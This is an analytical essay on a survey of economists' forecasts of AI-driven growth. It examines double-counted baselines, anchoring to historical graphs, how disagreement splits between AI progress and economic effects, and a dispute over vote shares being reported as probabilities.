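Neither report separates out AI's contribution to growth. The economists' slow scenario gives 2.0% growth for the late 2040s, which is above both long-range forecasts, so faster AI progress can't explain that part of the gap. The economists may have expected AI to raise growth even in the slow scenario, given less weight to an aging population, or unintentionally stayed close to the recent average. Part of the gap comes from total factor productivity, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to grow by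 1.1% a year in the late 2040s, compared with the economists' 1.5%.

An official baseline is a predictive default, because it includes everything the forecaster expects to happen. Measuring AI's effect requires a counterfactual default, which is the growth that would occur without AI. Suppose a budget office forecasts growth of 1.6% and attributes 0.2 points of that to AI. Someone who treats the 1.6% as growth without AI and adds half a point for AI will count the 0.2 points twice.

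One superforecaster in the survey used this kind of addition. The forecaster assumed total growth of 1% in 2026, then added a percentage point for AI to a 2% baseline in each of the next three years, for an average of 2.5%. That is reasonable if the economy would grow 2% a year without AI. But if the 2% comes from past growth, using it as a baseline already assumes a steady supply of new technologies, and AI may be one of them.

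Some researchers avoid this problem by estimating AI's effect separately, but their estimates differ widely. Karger and colleagues cite a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection that AI will make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035. They also cite an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the most exposed countries, which would add up to between 4% and 14% over a decade.

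### Diffusion or anchoring

In their written explanations, the economists most often gave slow diffusion as their reason for expecting modest growth. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, lower immigration, an aging population, and shortages of energy and chips. One economist noted that many uses of AI never show up in GDP, and that cheaper medical diagnoses could even reduce the measured output of some industries.

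These reasons fit the first forecast well. If AI reached the rapid scenario's abilities only at the end of 2030, firms would have had no time to reorganize around it. The reasons fit the second forecast less easily. A delay of two to four decades after 2030 would end between 2050 and 2070, and several economists expected AI to spread faster than electricity did. One wrote that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity, but that AI would not take so long. Another expected AI's effect to be mostly complete by 2050, partly because firms can rent computing power without building anything.

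The comparison with electricity can still explain the size of the second forecast. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected total factor productivity to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. That is a little faster than the roughly 2% a year of the 1920s, the best decade of factory electrification. Someone who expected AI to raise productivity much as the electric motor did, but to arrive somewhat sooner, would make about the same forecast.

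But no motor could do most of what people do. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI able to do virtually everything would not be normal if companies deployed it within a decade. The rapid scenario describes AI nearly this capable, but leaves open whether anyone would deploy it. An economist who forecasts 3.5% may expect laws, habits and investment to delay its use for decades, or may not have fully considered what it could do.

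Anchoring could also explain these numbers. Each question about the economy came with a graph of past values, and the graph for growth ended at 2.4%. To explain how to average growth over several years, the question gave an example in which the economy grew by 2.5% one year and 2.9% the next, an average of about 2.7%. A respondent with no firm view therefore saw several numbers close to 2.5%, and the median forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.4% or 2.5% in all four groups.

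In their discussion, Karger and colleagues ask why even the AI experts forecast less growth than some people in the industry do, and suggest that respondents may have "over-anchored to historical data". They also suggest that their sample and scenarios may have missed the most extreme expectations about AI's abilities.

The written reasons don't rule out anchoring, because people can start from a number on the screen and then think of sincere reasons for staying near it. The higher forecasts under rapid progress don't rule it out either, because anyone asked for three numbers labeled slow, moderate and rapid will probably give rising numbers, and people who adjust from an anchor typically don't adjust far enough. But extending recent growth is often a good method, as the 2022 forecasting tournament showed.

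The design can't show whether anchoring or diffusion explains the forecasts, because every respondent saw the same graph of past growth. A fair test would show a random third of respondents growth since 1980, another third growth since 1950 and the rest no graph. The longer graph would include 1951–1973, when growth averaged just over 4%. If it raised forecasts for the late 2040s by half a point, anchoring would be a likely explanation, since economists already know about the postwar boom. Diffusion would be a better explanation if the forecasts stayed the same.

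A second survey doesn't help much. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked its own members a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the first survey, but still forecast growth of 2.5% for 2025–2029. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one should raise the forecast by only 0.13 percentage points (0.10 × 1.3), which rounding could easily hide, so the 2.5% forecast doesn't show that the economists refused to move away from the trend.

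### Where the economists disagree

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance, or spread, of the economists' forecasts. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios, which left two possibilities, rapid progress or something less.

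Imagine picking an economist at random, then picking one of the two possibilities using that economist's probabilities, and finally drawing a growth rate from the range the economist considers likely in that case. If you did this many times, the growth rates would differ for four reasons:

| Source of variation in growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
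| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from individual economists being unsure. Nearly all of their disagreement is about how much the economy would grow at a given level of AI. The pattern is similar for forecasts of the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. For 2050, 40% of the variation in these forecasts comes from disagreement about the effects of AI and other forces within a scenario, and 0.2% comes from disagreement about which scenario will happen.

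Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong, but the 0.3% results from how little the economists expected rapid AI progress to add to growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more, so they did disagree about AI. But they thought rapid progress would add only about one point to growth in the first period, compared with the other scenarios. Two economists with probabilities of 6.7% and 20% would therefore differ by only 0.13 points in their growth forecasts. If both had thought rapid progress would add 20 points, the same disagreement would have separated their forecasts by 2.7 points.

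The values in the last row of the table are tiny because these economists think AI's abilities matter little for growth. Among people who expect very capable AI to cause explosive growth, disagreement about when it will arrive could matter most, as Cunningham argued. If the graph lowered the forecasts for the rapid scenario, it also made disagreement about AI look less important than it is.

The conditional forecasts are better evidence against Cunningham. When the economists assumed AI that surpasses people at most tasks, their median forecast for the late 2040s was still only 3.5%, so a skeptical economist could accept an AI company's forecast of what its models will do and still reject its forecast for the economy. This inference assumes that the economist and the company have the same AI in mind, and they may not. The rapid scenario covers everything from novels to plumbing, and respondents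 who departed from it usually imagined better software and worse robots than it describes. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI, but they doubt that much of it is.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also moved some disagreement about AI into the wrong row. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a probability of 17% or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. Since they expected moderate progress to add 0.6 points to growth in the first period, moving 43 percentage points of probability between the two scenarios would change a forecast by about a quarter of a point. That is twice the effect of the disagreement about the probability of rapid progress, but small compared with the disagreement about growth under rapid progress, where the middle half of forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%.

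### A floor under the forecasts

The three scenarios came from LEAP, which had used them in its first survey in 2025. That November, the Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, makes songs as good as a major label's and does an hour of well-defined assistant work as well as a competent person. Household robots can unload a dishwasher in some modern homes. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view, and the critic worried that the lowest option would raise everyone's expectations.

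One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the scenario that matched best, so someone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose "slow". The author added that some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. A commenter found that complaint hard to believe, and suggested making the lowest scenario one in which AI's abilities did not significantly improve after 2025, with a separate question about what AI could already do. This would have separated disagreements about AI's current abilities from disagreements about its future progress, which the survey mixed together.

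AI's progress in software has since made the slow scenario look much less ambitious. The evaluation group METR estimated that the best models in August 2025 had at least a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take professionals up to about two hours. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. They have therefore probably met the slow scenario's standard of completing half of all eight-hour freelance jobs, four years early. Some doubt remains because test tasks usually come with clear instructions, while freelance clients often change their minds, and because the scenario also requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as a professional.

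In the slow scenario, AI also rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, which is no longer true of mathematics after the proofs of 2026. But the critic pointed out that Metaculus users, who are usually optimistic about AI, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. A panel in 2030 could easily find that AI matches the rapid scenario in mathematics and the slow one in household robotics. Its choice of scenario would then depend on which field it considered more important.

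The critic was therefore probably too pessimistic about software but still had a fair complaint about the survey, because a scale can influence people's answers even when it moves them in the right direction. In both the economists' survey and LEAP's February survey, every group's median probability for the moderate scenario was between 45% and 55%, though the groups ranged from AI company staff to members of the public and might be expected to disagree more. They may all have judged moderate progress about as likely as not, or many respondents may have favored the moderate scenario because it was in the middle.

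Researchers could test this by giving a random half of respondents a slower set of scenarios: stagnation, the present "slow" and the present "moderate". If those respondents still gave about half of the probability to the middle scenario, that would show that the answers depend heavily on the scale. In the discussion under the post, the panel author said LEAP was already running framing tests and would publish more about them.

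### Votes reported as probabilities

The critic's second objection was to how the Forecasting Research Institute interpreted LEAP's numbers. LEAP had asked its members what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A forecast of a scenario's vote share is different from the probability of that scenario. Suppose one panelist is certain that in 2030 the vote will be 22% slow, 55% moderate and 23% rapid. She should answer 23% for rapid progress, although she is sure it will lose. Another panelist thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will be so advanced that everyone votes for rapid progress, and a 77% chance that nobody will. If he gives the average of these outcomes, he also answers 23%. The survey would record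 the same number for both panelists, even though they have very different expectations.

The institute asked about votes because nobody can objectively measure which of three long descriptions best fits the world, but the institute can count votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them well. The author initially defended calling the answers probabilities. After more criticism, including from another forum user, titotal, the institute corrected the report and its own forum announcement. By 2 December 2025, the report stated that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress as the closest match.

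The economists' survey avoided this problem by asking for the probability that each scenario would get the most votes. But the page with that question also showed an earlier expert panel's average predictions of each scenario's vote share, which were 29.8% for slow progress, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. Respondents who trusted those figures should have been nearly certain that moderate progress would win, since it was 18 points ahead.

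The economists instead gave moderate progress an average probability of 47.4%, within a point of the vote share they had just seen. But they gave slow progress about nine points more than the earlier panel had, and rapid progress about eight points less, so they didn't just copy the figures. Perhaps they were too unsure about AI to trust the earlier panel much, or perhaps some of them mistook the vote shares for probabilities and adjusted from there. Everyone saw the same three numbers, so the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.
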